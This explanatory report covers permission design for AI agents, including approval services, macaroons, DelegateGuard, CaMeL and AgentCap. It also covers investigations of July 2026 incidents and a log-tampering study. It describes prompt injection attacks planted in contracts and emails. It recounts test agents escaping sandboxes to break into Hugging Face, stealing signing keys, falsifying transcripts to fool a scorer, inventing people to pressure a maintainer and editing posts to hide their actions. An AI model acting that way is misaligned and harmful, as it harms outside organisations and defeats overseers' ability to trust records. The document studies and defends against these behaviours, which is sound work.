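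A list of verified accounts is mostly enough to check a payout, since sending money to the shop's own account is usually fine. But when the call claims an approval, a list of reviewers shows only who *could* have approved the change. No rule about the call's inputs can establish whether Alice did approve it, because that depends on what she did.

The company can solve this by giving the agent a tool that only requests approval for a change. Alice responds on a separate page after logging in, and the approval service takes her name from her login and writes the record itself. In capability terms, the agent has a reference that lets it request approval, but only Alice has the reference needed to respond. As in ScopeGate's policy, nothing that counts as proof of approval comes from the model.

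The record also has to identify exactly what Alice approved. If it contains only the name "fix-date-handling", the agent could edit the code afterwards and the approval would appear to cover the new version. The service can prevent this by storing a hash of the code Alice saw. Before the company's release system publishes any code, it should look up the approval in the service and compare the stored hash with the hash of that code, rather than trust the agent's claim that the code was approved.

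An approval number supplied by the agent isn't enough either. The Model Context Protocol has a similar rule for the reference numbers that servers use to keep track of a shopping cart or workflow. Servers must not accept such a number as proof of who is calling, because someone else may have obtained or guessed it. They should tie it to the user it was issued to. The release system should also confirm that an approval number belongs to this change and that Alice had authority to approve it.

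Even with these checks, the agent can influence Alice through what it tells her. It might describe a risky change as a small fix or report that all 212 tests passed when three failed. The approval page can reduce this risk by taking the code directly from the repository and the test results from a run the agent couldn't alter.

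## Passing narrower permissions from one agent to another

ScopeGate checks one agent's calls against one policy. Many systems use several agents, and an agent that delegates a task also has to pass on some permissions. Suppose Alice asks an agent to summarize a confidential contract. This lead agent writes the summary and hands it to another agent, the formatter, to lay out. Somebody has hidden a sentence in the contract with instructions to send the most sensitive clauses to an outside web address.

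*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar case to show how delegation can go wrong. The formatter might send the clauses to the outside address because its tools allow it. It might start another agent with more permissions than it has. Or Alice might cancel the task and the formatter might carry on with a token that still works. In each case the formatter has more authority than formatting needs, or keeps it for too long.

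The usual remedy is attenuation, which means deriving a narrower permission from one already held, never a broader one.

### Macaroons

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, described a token that its holder can narrow without contacting the service that issued it. A macaroon contains an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a signature. The signature is an HMAC, a hash that also takes a secret key, so nobody can compute it without the key. If Alice keeps her contract in an online document service, the signatures could build up like this:

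- s0 = HMAC of (the service's secret key, the token's identifier)
- s1 = HMAC of (s0, "only contract 17")
- s2 = HMAC of (s1, "read only")

The service gives Alice the token with s0, which works for all her documents. Her software adds the first caveat and gives the lead agent the token with s1. The formatter needs to look up the contract's headings, so the lead agent adds "read only" and passes on the token with s2.

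Each token carries only its latest signature. The formatter can add another caveat because s2 is the key for the next step. To remove "read only", it would need s1, which it never received and can't work out from s2. The service checks a token by recomputing the chain from its secret key, then confirms that the request satisfies every caveat. The plain hash chain described earlier lacked this protection, since a forger could recompute it without a key.

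A caveat can also require proof from another service, for example that Alice is still logged in.

Macaroons are still text, and whoever holds one can use it unless a caveat ties it to something like a network address. The lead agent also keeps its own broader token, and if the formatter can read that token in a shared folder, narrowing the formatter's own token achieves nothing. Only the issuing service can check an HMAC macaroon, because nobody else has the key. *CAPMAS* (2026), which applies such tokens to delegation between agents, mentions a similar format called Biscuit that uses public-key signatures instead. *CAPMAS* also shows why ordinary login tokens are unsuitable, because an agent that handles a user's projects would inherit that user's access to personnel records.

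### Taking permissions back

Revoking a macaroon is awkward because the document service may have no record of the formatter's token. One answer is to make tokens expire quickly. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests about five minutes, after which the agent has to get a new one. The formatter could then keep using its token for up to five minutes after Alice cancels. That can be long enough to do harm, since a short token lifetime didn't stop the TanStack attackers.

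Another solution is to record each token's parent in the token itself, so that the service can check the whole chain at each request. Revoking the lead agent's token then stops the formatter too, but longer chains take longer to check.

The broker in *Delegation Without Trust* issues a new token at each step and refuses any token whose ancestor it has revoked. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a hijacked sub-agent could reach 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when agents passed on the original token. With the broker, the sub-agent's reach depended on its task and not on how much the company had connected. That result is more useful than the size of the gap, which depends on how many actions the simulation included.

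### How DelegateGuard checks a call

DelegateGuard keeps permissions in a table outside the agents. A trusted program, the adapter, turns Alice's request into the first entry. Each capability is an unforgeable identifier for an entry, which Tran-Truong and colleagues call a grant. The capability is "purpose-bound" because the grant includes a purpose as well as a list of permitted actions. In the contract example, the main parts would be:

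| Part of the grant | Lead agent | Formatter |
|---|---|---|
| Holder (h) | Lead agent | Formatter |
| Purpose (p) | Summarize the contract | Format the summary |
| Data labels (L) | Confidential contract | Confidential contract |
| Operations (O) | Read, transform, transmit, delegate | Transform, transmit |
| Destinations (S) | Reply to Alice, internal systems | Reply to Alice |

A grant also records how many more times the holder's authority can pass down the chain, and whether somebody has revoked it. When an agent proposes to move data, DelegateGuard permits this only if:

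1. the agent is the capability's holder;
2. the action's purpose is within p;
3. the operation is in O;
4. every label on the data is in L;
5. the destination is in S;
6. neither this capability nor any ancestor is revoked.

The outside web address isn't in the formatter's S, so the planted instruction fails at the fifth check. The lead agent also can't add the address when it delegates, because a child grant may not contain anything its parent lacks. If Alice cancels, DelegateGuard revokes the lead agent's capability and every capability derived from it, so a formatter that resumes an hour later can't send anything.

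### The adversary and the four baselines

The attacker in these tests can plant text in tool results, in memory that agents share, or in messages between agents. Any agent that reads the text may propose anything. The attacker can't forge a capability, and can't alter or bypass DelegateGuard.

DelegateGuard stopped all 45 attacks in a basic test. Tran-Truong and colleagues point out that any correct implementation would, since each attack asked for something outside the grant. They then tried 26 attacks, most of which stayed within the agent's permissions. An agent might leave the labels off the data, for instance, or pass a secret to another agent through shared memory. They compared DelegateGuard with four baselines:

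- no restrictions;
- a fixed list of allowed destinations;
- rules about which labels may go to which destinations;
- an output monitor that blocks any message containing a planted secret.

Three of the 26 attacks leaked data past DelegateGuard, all in a code-review task. The agent had to post a comment on a repository that outsiders could read, and it included details of an unpublished vulnerability. The same three attacks leaked data past the fixed list. No data leaked past the output monitor, but it blocked four of five legitimate messages.

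The results were similar when scripted agents ran five complete workflows, with 45 attacked runs and 45 normal runs for each treatment:

| Treatment | Attacked runs that leaked | Normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 73% | 100% |
| Fixed list | 20% | 100% |
| Label rules | 20% | 100% |
| Output monitor | 0% | 20% |
| DelegateGuard | 20% | 100% |

By this measure DelegateGuard is no better than a fixed list. But it refused ten other attempts that the fixed list permitted. In five, an agent tried to act after its task had been canceled, and in the other five, an agent tried to send the wrong data to an allowed destination. However, DelegateGuard relies on correct labels to refuse the wrong data. In the design, trusted connectors attach these labels, but in the test with 26 attacks, the untrusted agent declared the labels itself.

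Tran-Truong and colleagues also ran the workflows with agents that used a language model, Qwen2.5-7B. The agents exchanged messages and could revise a plan after a refusal. Leaks fell from 38 of 45 attacked runs to 9, all in code review. In one email task, the model retried the same outside address after a refusal, and DelegateGuard refused again. Qwen2.5-7B is a small, old model. A stronger one would face the same checks, but it might be better at finding harmful actions that pass them.

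The initial grant matters at least as much as the checks. When the researchers added one outside address to that grant "for convenience", 30 of the 45 basic attacks succeeded.

### Why the code-review leaks can't be fixed this way

The paper's Proposition 1 shows that the code-review leaks result from what the monitor checks, not from a bug. A monitor can't prevent a leak to a destination that the agent is allowed to use and outsiders can read if the monitor checks who is acting, for what purpose, with what kind of data, and where the data is going, but not what the message says or how long it is.

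More precisely, let the monitor's decision depend only on the holder h, purpose p, operation o, labels L, destination s and chain of capabilities, and not on the content or volume of the message. Then for every s that is both authorized under an active chain and externally observable, there is an execution in which the monitor lets arbitrary secret content out through s. The proof is short:

1. Since s is authorized, the monitor permits some harmless message with the values (h, p, o, L, s).
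2. Replace the harmless text with a secret and keep those values.
3. The monitor's inputs are the same, so it permits this message too.
4. Anyone who can read s now has the secret.

Zhao's proof about incomplete logs has the same form, and the bill in Lampson's example had the same weakness.

Step 2 assumes that the labels stay the same when the text changes. If trusted software labeled everything correctly, a secret from another project would arrive with a different label and the monitor could block it. The word "arbitrary" is therefore too strong for a system with reliable labels. Reliable labels wouldn't have helped in the code-review task, where the agent was allowed to handle the vulnerability data and post about it.

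To compensate, Tran-Truong and colleagues propose checking content at destinations that outsiders can read, using either an output monitor or declassification, a trusted step that decides what may be released. They leave building the combination to future work. It would probably do well on their benchmark. The four legitimate messages that the output monitor blocked were going to the user or an internal system, so a monitor that checked only public destinations would have let them through. But the monitor they tested looked for a known marker, and an agent can reword a real secret in a way that such a monitor could miss.

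### CaMeL's fixed plans

DelegateGuard attaches permissions to agents. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, attaches them to data. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder. A model that sees only this request writes a short program, roughly like this:

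```python
email = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", email)
send_email(address, "Remember our meeting tomorrow")
```

A separate, quarantined model with no tools reads the email and returns an address. Text planted in the email can't add a step, because the program is complete before any model reads the email, but it could still make the quarantined model return an attacker's address. CaMeL therefore tags every value with its source and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., *CaMeLoT*, 2026). Before `send_email` runs, CaMeL checks the address's tag against a policy and, because the address came from an email, can refuse the call or ask the user. In CaMeL, these tags are called capabilities, although a tag isn't a reference that lets its holder do anything.

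This security makes agents much less useful. AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks, such as email and banking, with attacks planted in the data. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite an early result in which CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but it completed only 29 of the 97 normal tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 18 of 48 on the banking tasks with its policies switched on. The setups differed, so these figures don't show a decline.

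Nikolaou and colleagues later extended CaMeL by checking the whole program before it runs, for example to confirm that a plan to disconnect a computer includes getting approval first. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that click on screens. These agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models, but a fake cookie notice could steer them into a harmful branch that their program already contained.

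In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, the extension most relevant to delegation, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A planted instruction in the applicant database didn't affect the agent that read the database. But the lead agent copied the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to an outsider.

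Their fix gives each request two parts, a trusted instruction and separate data that never reaches the receiving agent's planner. Across five models and 949 attacks per model, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the fix. The rate without CaMeL varied widely between models. It was 36.1% for GPT-4.1 and zero for GPT-5.5, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might still succeed against GPT-5.5. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the fix lowered it by another 3.2, with smaller losses for the two strongest models.

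### AgentCap

The newest results come from *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, November 2026), which describes a system that issues a signed token for each tool call it approves. Each token covers one action on one resource, for one agent in one session. In the paper's banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once.

AgentCap also checks where sensitive values came from. It refuses a payment if the recipient appears only in an untrusted document, but the payment can go ahead if Alice named that recipient in her request. ScopeGate would need the recipient to be on a list in advance.

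In AgentCap, an agent can pass its permission to another agent in the same session with a shorter lifetime, fewer uses, and less room for further delegation, but the action and resource must stay the same. This is less flexible than a macaroon, since a lead agent with access to a folder couldn't pass on access to just one file. At each call, AgentCap checks every signature in the chain and whether anyone has revoked any part of it. In a small test, it rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in another session.

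The main tests used AgentDojo and InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions:

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | Attack success with AgentCap | Change in normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | −3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0.0% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | −11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0.0% | −5.9 points |

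AgentCap seems to give up much less usefulness than CaMeL for similar protection. However, each result comes from a single run, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the policies after reading the benchmarks' tools and normal tasks. A company would have to write policies for tasks it hasn't seen. Some attacks that still worked on GPT-4o used values that the policy didn't protect. Others only needed the model to write something misleading in its answer, which AgentCap doesn't check.

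### What narrower permissions do for a record

None of these papers tests whether an agent with narrow permissions writes false records, so we can only infer what they mean for oversight. Attenuation can deny an agent access to most records. In the example of the date-handling bug, a lead agent could permit a testing agent only to add lines to the test results, and only for ten minutes. If a planted instruction hijacked the testing agent, the agent still couldn't access the approvals, the earlier entries or the signing key.

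It could still add a false passing result to the test results. The proof of Proposition 1 also holds with a false entry in place of the secret, because a monitor that ignores content treats true and false entries alike. A content check helps less here than with leaks, because an output monitor can search for a known secret but can't recognize a false test result without knowing the real one.

Permissions that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) lets a company forbid combinations of actions within a session, such as reading confidential files and sending outside email. When an agent delegates, it can remove permissions or add prohibitions, but not the reverse. A company could probably use these rules to stop the same session from both editing tests and recording their results. The results would then have to come from a test runner outside the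 session. Muruaga doesn't claim to determine whether a permitted action is the right one.

In AgentCap, the code that makes each decision also writes the audit log's record of it, and the record's number goes into the signed token, so a reviewer can trace an action to the decision that allowed it. Each request also includes an "intent", such as paying a bill, which the model supplies. The log can reliably show that the agent declared this intent, but not that it was the real reason.

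A log should also record the whole chain of delegation. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, observes that existing policy engines typically reduce the chain to the most recent caller. A log built on such an engine would include the formatter but not Alice or the lead agent.

Delegation can make a record wrong even without an attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw sub-agents return data for nearby dates when they couldn't find data for the requested ones. The lead agent's program had been fixed in advance, and it sometimes continued without detecting the substitution. The resulting report would contain real measurements from the wrong period, and every permission check along the chain would have passed. To catch the error, the program would have to compare the dates in the answer with the dates it requested.

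## Which records investigators could trust after the July 2026 incidents

Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents had acted against real outside systems or people during cybersecurity tests. The testers had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. Investigators had to use records that the agents had partly written and could sometimes change.

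### The three disclosures

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit known software flaws. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through a shared internal package store. Some used the store to reach the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

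Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the detection to an AI-assisted system that looks for connections between warning signs in the company's security data. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent was responsible, but not which model. The day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

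An alert about OpenAI's systems followed on 19 July, and OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their findings on 20 July. OpenAI had recovered stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced, and Hugging Face had found the address of OpenAI's package store during its investigation. OpenAI (2026) announced the connection on 21 July.

OpenAI's own records contained much earlier signs. In its August technical report, OpenAI writes that around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders found an administrator-level compromise of the package store. They rebuilt the store, and the tests resumed on 7 July. In hindsight, OpenAI accepts that some of these signs could have led to an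 earlier response.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorized access to an organization's production systems. They happened in a test environment run by a partner company, Irregular, which left it connected to the internet after a misunderstanding with Anthropic. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's count of six runs, four of which affected the same organization.

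The earliest of these incidents happened in April, about three months before Anthropic found it. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, which compared the three disclosures, notes that the affected organizations hadn't detected the activity themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports a fourth incident, from January, that Anthropic didn't discover until August.

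AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer, who refused. The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour.

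### Who wrote each record

| Event | Record | Who wrote it | Could the agents change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face's server logs | Hugging Face's systems | Perhaps in part, since agents gained full control of at least one production machine |
| OpenAI | Action logs from an outside sandbox | Software on a machine the agents had taken over | Yes |
| OpenAI | Transcripts of the test runs | OpenAI's evaluation software | Yes, to some extent |
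| OpenAI | Messages between agents | The agents | They tried, but investigators saw no attempt succeed |
| Anthropic | Transcripts with Claude's full reasoning | The evaluation software | Unclear |
| AISI | Network monitoring | AISI's security systems | Probably not, since no agent attacked AISI's systems |
| AISI | Transcripts with summaries of the reasoning | The evaluation software, with summaries from the model's developer | Probably not, for the same reason |
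| AISI | Posts and proposed code changes on GitHub | The agent, through accounts it had created | Yes, and it did |

Anthropic could read Claude's full reasoning in the transcripts, but AISI had only summaries, which it warns may be less faithful.

### Hugging Face's logs and OpenAI's transcripts

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Hugging Face recovered these actions from the agents' logs on the outside sandbox, not from its own servers alone. The agents had full control of that sandbox and could have deleted or rewritten anything on it.

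Hugging Face then compared those actions with its own platform logs. If both records contain the same command, a forger would have had to alter both. Hugging Face had no such check for actions that never reached its servers, and its count covers only the actions it could recover.

OpenAI's transcripts contain information that Hugging Face's servers couldn't record, including which agent acted and what it wrote while deciding what to do. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined about 1,300 of these transcripts with a researcher from Redwood Research. Their report is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

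The transcripts changed the account of why the agents carried out the attack. Hugging Face had inferred that they wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's first disclosure gave the same explanation. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many of them already believed that their tasks were impossible and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. Hugging Face's logs might have looked much the same with either motive. The transcripts do support Hugging Face's statement that it cut the agents off on 13 July.

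METR also used the agents' messages to estimate how much was missing from their transcripts. The agents had used the package store as a message board, leaving each other more than 70,000 messages and files. METR picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It estimated that the agents in its dataset wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages, but that many transcripts had gaps. METR thinks its dataset included a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

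The messages themselves are less reliable evidence than this suggests. OpenAI copied them on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of the system that stored them. METR considers it unlikely that agents had materially altered the messages, but it had no transcripts from the last few days to check.

### Falsified entries in the transcripts

METR and Redwood examined roughly 1,300 transcripts and found that agents had falsified the record of some of their tool calls in at least 96 of them, or about 7%. Every case they found was a small, obvious test. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because METR's automated search missed some cases the investigators knew about.

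METR's dataset consisted mainly of agents that had used the message board, where they shared ways to cheat. The 7% therefore isn't a rate for all of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched in the evaluation.

More careful falsification might have left nothing to find. METR argues that the gap between the crude tests it saw and tampering that erases its own traces is large enough that it would have expected to see some attempts in between. That seems reasonable, but to measure how many changes reviewers miss, researchers would have to make changes themselves in a controlled test.

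OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, but METR found altered entries in the transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different copy of the transcripts. If they use the same copy, METR's finding should carry more weight because it rests on specific altered entries.

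The agents' written reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not human investigators. According to METR, the scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained its answer. But METR later relied on the same transcripts, so a false entry meant for the scorer could also have misled the investigators.

### Write access to future evidence

In AISI's most serious case, after someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Anyone who read the page afterwards would have seen the agent's revised account. Lowenstein Sandler advises organizations to consider whether agents need write access to systems that may later provide evidence and, if they do, to keep a separate log that nobody can alter.

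"Write access" combines permissions that a company can often separate. An agent that reports on its work needs to create posts, but rarely needs to edit or delete old ones. A company could route the agent's requests to the website through a service that accepts new posts, keeps a copy of each, and refuses later changes.

That arrangement works only for accounts the company controls. AISI's agent had created its own accounts, so AISI had no way to withhold permission to edit those posts. AISI would have had to restrict which sites the agent could reach, or record the content of each post before it left the sandbox.

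Investigators can also destroy evidence when they clean up. AISI and GitHub removed what the agent had left behind, which protected other users but meant outside researchers could no longer examine it. OpenAI describes preserving publicly accessible files before removing them. Even then, outsiders have to rely on the organization that holds the copies.

### Credentials that outlast a session

One of AISI's agents left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found the accounts and used them. This makes the website's records harder to interpret, since several agents' actions appear under one name. OpenAI had a similar problem before July. Many of its research workloads shared one credential for the package store, so the credential alone couldn't show which agent had made a request.

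OpenAI's agents also left behind signing-key material, which is more powerful than an account. On 13 July, agents obtained the key that the package store used to sign administrator tokens. On 19 July, agents in a separate run, using a different internal model, recovered material left over from the earlier activity and used it to create a new administrator token. OpenAI notes that agents able to do this don't need to maintain access to the system.

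Making each token expire after five minutes wouldn't have helped, because anyone with the signing key can issue another. Until the key is replaced, an administrator's name in a log shows only that the request came from someone who could produce a valid token. A company can reduce this risk by keeping signing keys away from agents' code, as the hosted coding agents described earlier try to do with their credentials.

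The broker in *Delegation Without Trust* can cancel every token derived from one it issued, but that doesn't revoke an agent's access to an account it opened on GitHub, because the account isn't derived from any of the company's tokens. When a session ends, the company therefore has to look for credentials that the agent created, copied or found, as well as those it was given.

Records need to last. Lowenstein Sandler suggests checking which records would still be available after 90 days. Ninety days wouldn't have been long enough for Anthropic's fourth incident, which went undiscovered for about seven months.

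Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The search could find only what the transcripts contained, and it relied on a Claude model to judge the behaviour of other Claude models.

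### How much the investigators could see

Three investigators from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read them. In one case, an agent had attached a harmless-sounding description to a malicious code change, and the model reviewing the transcript failed to make clear that the description was deceptive. METR noticed no deliberate lying by the reviewing models but isn't confident that it would have.

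OpenAI also controlled much of the investigators' access. It chose which dates the investigation covered, ran the searches that produced the transcripts, and could redact any non-public information from the report. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report notes. The team couldn't query the internal model that drove most of the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the wider access METR had called for, including the ability to run all the models involved and search their training data.

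OpenAI provided more access than it had first planned. The team began with about 285 transcripts and two days on site. After the team pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited it back twice and supplied most of the remaining transcripts.

None of the three disclosures describes ordinary commercial use. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. But tampering also happens outside such tests. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents involving agents that AI companies had deployed internally, and that some of these agents tried to hide what they had done.

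### The remedies

The alert on 28 July came from general security monitoring, so AISI is introducing monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a run. It will also require evaluators to justify giving an agent internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) said the company was analysing its own incidents and the one at AISI in depth. METR will also review the incidents at both organizations.

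OpenAI removed the package store from its research sandboxes and now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls. It also expanded its automated monitoring of models' reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning result.

OpenAI says that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and METR found that they showed little interest in altering that reasoning. A future agent might be less open, and false entries in the transcripts could also mislead a monitor that reads nothing else. OpenAI is adding sensors on the machines that run the sandboxes, which could provide a second record if the agents can't access the sensors or their logs.

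## An experiment on logs that agents' own software writes

METR could not tell how many falsified entries it had missed in OpenAI's transcripts, because nobody knew how many there were. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Hearsay* by falsifying agents' logs themselves. They then had people, language models and simple programs look for the changes, and counted how many were found. They released the study in September and extended it later in the autumn. The hash-chain result that Zhao cites comes from this study.

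The title refers to the courtroom rule that a party's own earlier statement can't prove that party's case. A harness's log is similar, since the harness produces the log of its own run. The researchers asked whether someone who wasn't present for the run could check such a log without trusting the harness.

### Sixteen frameworks without an outside check

They began by examining the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenHands, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Claude Code was left out because its source isn't public. Claude Sonnet 5 scored each framework three times on ten properties and had to quote a file and line for each score. The property that matters here is having a tamper-evident log that an outsider can check against something the framework didn't write.

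None of the sixteen frameworks had one. Three partly qualified because they had an append-only log, but a reader had to trust the software that wrote it. On a separate scale, fourteen scored zero because they either keep no lasting session log or rewrite or delete their log in normal use.

DeepSeek V4 Pro repeated the scoring and also found no framework with such a log. The two models' scores on this property differed only for aider, which DeepSeek V4 Pro scored as partly meeting it, and human judges decided that it didn't. Two people also judged 33 of Claude Sonnet 5's scores on other properties and agreed with 26 (79%), just under the 80% minimum the researchers had set. Still, a second program keeping its own log would be hard to overlook in the source code, so the count of zero is probably right. The count covers only what the frameworks come with. A company can add an outside record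 itself, as GitHub does with the firewall and API proxy around its coding agents.

### The runs and the readers

The experiments used five open-source harnesses: aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent. People usually supervise aider, cline and opencode as they work, but here all five ran unattended. Each harness attempted fourteen tasks twice. Each task was to fix a bug that made a test fail. Eight tasks use small new projects to re-create failures from real production incidents, such as a "dry run" option that changes data anyway. The other six come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in Python projects.

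The three main sets of runs differed in the model that drove the harness:

| Set | Model | Harnesses | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Claude Sonnet 5 | All five | 140 |
| Second | DeepSeek V4 Pro | All five | 140 |
| Third | GPT-5.5 | aider, SWE-agent, mini-SWE-agent | 84 |

While the harness kept its usual log, a sandbox separately recorded the traffic between the harness and the model, the programs that ran, and the files that changed.

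Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro then read the primary logs. They had to list the agent's steps, name the fault it had worked on, and decide whether its change fixed the fault. Each log came with two files that the benchmark wrote: the output of the failing test from before the run, and a list of the final code changes. The researchers also recruited people to do several of the same tasks, and 33 participants finished.

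### Who wrote the quoted passages

Readers had to support their answers with quotations. A program looked up each quotation in the file that the reader had cited and labelled it by who had written that passage. In the earlier example of the date-handling bug, the labels would work like this:

| Label | Author of the passage | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narration | The agent | A message in which the agent reports that all tests pass |
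| Corroborated | A tool whose output the harness recorded, or anything outside the harness | "212 passed", copied from the test program |
| Witnessed | Only something outside the harness | The benchmark's copy of the failing test output |

Every witnessed passage also counts as corroborated. For corroborated passages that were not witnessed, the evidence is weaker than the term suggests, because a harness could invent a tool's output or copy it from a doctored test program.

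The results for the primary runs were:

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs for which the reader named the right fault | 91% | 74% | 81% |
| Quotations the reader called corroborated | 86.7% | 96.2% | 94.0% |
| Quotations that were corroborated | 68.8% | 41.1% | 48.4% |
| Quotations that were witnessed | 21.5% | 16.0% | 16.1% |

The logs clearly helped with diagnosis, since the same readers named the fault in only 3% to 17% of runs when they had just the final code. But all three overestimated how well the logs supported their answers, by 18 points for Claude Sonnet 5, 55 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 46 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Claude Sonnet 5's overestimate rose to 30 points on the GPT-5.5 runs. A company that has a model review a log and rate how well it supports the model's answer should therefore expect an inflated rating.

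The figures in the bottom row are low partly because the design let only the benchmark's two files count as witnessed. They also depend on log length. In the shorter logs from GPT-5.5's runs, 29% of Claude Sonnet 5's quotations were witnessed, more than the researchers' predicted maximum of 25%.

When readers named the fault, 49% to 70% of their quotations were witnessed, compared with only 2% to 9% when they listed the agent's steps. An outsider could therefore confirm what had been wrong with the code, but had to rely on the harness's own record for nearly all of the agent's steps. In a typical run, the readers' lists included only a third to two fifths of the relevant actions, though the readers rarely invented any.

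The accuracy figures may be somewhat high. Three models graded the answers, and one of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was also a reader. An answer counted as correct if two graders accepted it. The strictest grader alone would have given the readers 72%, 49% and 59%. Human graders accepted 12 of 25 sampled answers, while the models had accepted 18.

### Detecting altered logs

To test whether readers notice tampering, the researchers altered copies of 115 primary logs. They deleted an entry in 46, rewrote one in 28 and added a false one in 41. Early versions were too easy to spot. For example, a copied entry might keep its original timestamp. The researchers showed Claude Sonnet 5 each altered copy beside the original and repaired their script until the model picked the altered copy only 57.5% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro still picked it 60.9% of the time, slightly better than guessing.

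Readers then judged altered and clean copies separately:

| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean copies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.7% | 20.0% |
| Human panel | 36.5% | 9.6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro found the most alterations, but mainly because it flagged logs so readily, including unaltered ones. Some of its false alarms came from placeholders that the researchers had substituted for repeated text in long logs. Three members of the twenty-person panel judged each copy, and the majority decided. The panel did best on added entries, finding 19 of 41, and worst on rewritten ones, finding 7 of 28.

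The researchers had predicted that detection would be close to chance, but every reader flagged altered copies more often than clean ones. It would still be hard to use any of them to screen logs, because most logs are presumably honest. If 10 of a company's 1,000 logs were altered, Claude Sonnet 5 would flag about 5 of the altered logs and 51 of the clean ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro would flag 8 or 9 of the altered logs and more than 400 clean ones.

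### Why the hash chain passed 28 false logs

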